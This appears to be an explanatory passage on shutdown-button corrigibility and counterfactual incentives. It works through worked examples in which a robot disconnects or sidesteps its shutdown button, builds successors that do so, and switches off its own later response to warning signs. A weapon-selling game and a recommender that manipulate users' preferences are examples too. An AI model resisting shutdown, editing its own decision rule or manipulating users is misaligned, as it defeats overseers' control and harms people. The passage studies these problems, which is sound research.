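A helper connected to the button can still tamper with it. Suppose the robot can hand its whole task to a successor that either maximises ordinary utility or has the same path-specific objective. The ordinary successor disconnects the button, which the robot scores at 5. The path-specific one saves its work, which the robot scores at 7.2. The robot would therefore give up as much as 2.2 units to pass on its objective.

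This reason can almost disappear. If saving is impossible and disconnecting the button lowers the score by only 0.01, the robot scores the ordinary successor at 5.99 and the other at 6. It will then build the ordinary one if building the other would lower the score by over 0.01 more. The objective excludes every route from the robot's action to the button, including the route through a successor, so the ordinary successor scores lower only because it wastes effort on disconnecting the button.

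*A Shutdown Problem Proposal* tries to make an agent's successors respond to the shutdown button without manipulating it. The AI contains two subagents. One pursues the normal goal as if the button were fixed in the unpressed position, and the other pursues shutdown as if it were fixed in the pressed position. Either can veto an action, in which case the AI takes a default action. The second subagent has a reason to veto a successor that ignores a press. But if a successor can manipulate the button without sacrificing anything else, neither subagent loses anything when it does, because each assumes that the button's position is fixed. In a comment, Everitt calls the proposal closely related to Taylor's causal indifference.

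### Whether the agent keeps its own objective

According to *The Veto Variable*, Everitt and three colleagues showed in 2016 that self-modification is harmless if an agent judges possible futures by its current utility function. If such an agent wants paperclips, it has no reason to make itself want staples later. With a path-specific objective, however, the baseline restarts at every decision, so the agent can expect to score the same situation differently later.

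Suppose the robot can take a shortcut that adds 1 unit of output but will bring the supervisor to the button, raising the chance of a press from 0.1 to 0.9. When the robot plans the shortcut, its baseline uses 0.1. Once the supervisor is there, the new baseline uses 0.9, and the robot will have an incentive to save its work. The robot can also switch off that later response before taking the shortcut.

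| Plan | Score when planning | Real expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Take the careful route and leave the button alone | 9 | 9 |
| Take the shortcut, then save when the supervisor arrives | 8.8 | 7.2 |
| Switch off the later response, then take the shortcut | 10 | 2 |

The robot would give up as much as 1 unit to switch off its response to warning signs, even though that response made its objective better than causal indifference. If it couldn't switch it off, it would choose the careful route, but only because it expected its later self to waste effort on saving.

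The designers could avoid the conflict by keeping the original baseline throughout. The robot would then use a press probability of 0.1 even with the supervisor beside the button, so it would have no reason to save its work. If the designers added outside events to the baseline, the robot could still respond to signs it hadn't caused. The designers therefore have to choose between an agent that responds to signs it has caused and one that has no reason to change its later decisions. The commenter who gave the coin-flip example recalled that Taylor knew of a version that responded to signs but was not reflectively consistent, meaning the agent would have an incentive to change its own decision rule.

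### Influence without an incentive

An agent can also change a protected variable systematically without trying to. Armstrong and Gorman illustrate this in *Counterfactual control incentives* with a mobile game that earns money by selling weapons. The game can match a new player against a stronger opponent who has an expensive weapon. The player loses, overrates the weapon and buys one. To remove the incentive to mislead players, the designers have the game choose opponents by predicting what each player would buy if their ranking of the weapons had not changed.

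This works if the choice is between a cheap sword and an expensive sword that is no better. Losing to either teaches the player the same skills, so only the ranking differs. With the original ranking restored, the game predicts that the player will buy the cheap sword, so it gains nothing by showing the expensive one.

Suppose the expensive weapon is a mace. Losing to it makes players overrate maces and also teaches them how to use one. The game has to predict what a player would buy if they had learned to use a mace but still ranked the weapons correctly. If no such player exists, the data can't show whether players buy maces because they overrate them or because they know how to use them. If the game learns to predict mace purchases from skill alone, restoring the original ranking doesn't change its predictions, and it keeps showing players the mace.

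A few unusual players could make the estimate worse. Armstrong and Gorman imagine an artist who never notices a weapon's power but buys the mace for its looks. Suppose 1,000 players lose to a mace and only two of them, both artists, keep their original ranking. If both buy maces, the game may predict that everyone with the original ranking would do the same, and base its treatment of all players on those two.

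In the comments on *Counterfactual control incentives*, one of the researchers who defined the incentive said they had renamed it an "instrumental control incentive" to distinguish influence used as a means from side effects. Armstrong thought the danger went beyond side effects, because an agent can learn to behave as if it were deliberately manipulating the variable.

Holtman used an example in the same comments to show what removing the incentive can still achieve. Suppose a website suggests five posts, one at a time, and a reader leaves after the first one they don't click. Readers click on each cat post with probability 0.5. They click on a first panda post with probability 0.4, but it changes their opinion so much that they then click on every later one. Five panda posts therefore bring 2 clicks on average, and five cat posts bring about 0.97. If the site instead predicts clicks from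 readers' original opinions, its estimate for the panda posts is only about 0.66, so it shows cats. But if every available post changes opinions, the site will still change them.

Holtman suggested that the game also protect players' knowledge of how to use the weapons, so that it would predict purchases as if neither knowledge nor rankings had changed. Holtman warned that each further variable treated this way makes the game worse at its task, and that the designers might as well pick opponents at random. Armstrong and Gorman preferred a counterfactual about a future random event, as in Armstrong's original utility indifference, because such an event provides no information about anything the agent can affect now. They were unsure whether a counterfactual about the agent's own policy, such as a default-policy baseline, also has this property.

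The influence can persist even when the game's predictions are correct. Suppose players really do buy maces because they have learned to use them. Showing the mace is then the most profitable choice even with everyone's original ranking restored, and each player who loses to it also comes to overrate it. Farquhar and colleagues call for more research on side effects that an agent's incentives encourage in this way.

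A test for intention would not detect the harm. Ward and colleagues propose guaranteeing an outcome in advance and checking whether the agent changes its behaviour. For example, researchers placed a coin in front of an agent trained on the video game CoinRun. The agent still headed for the end of the level, so it had not been going there to collect the coin. If testers guaranteed that every player would overrate the mace, a game that predicts purchases from players' skills would keep choosing the same opponents. The test would correctly find no intention to change the rankings. Testers would have to measure players' rankings before and after a match to discover that the game changes them anyway.
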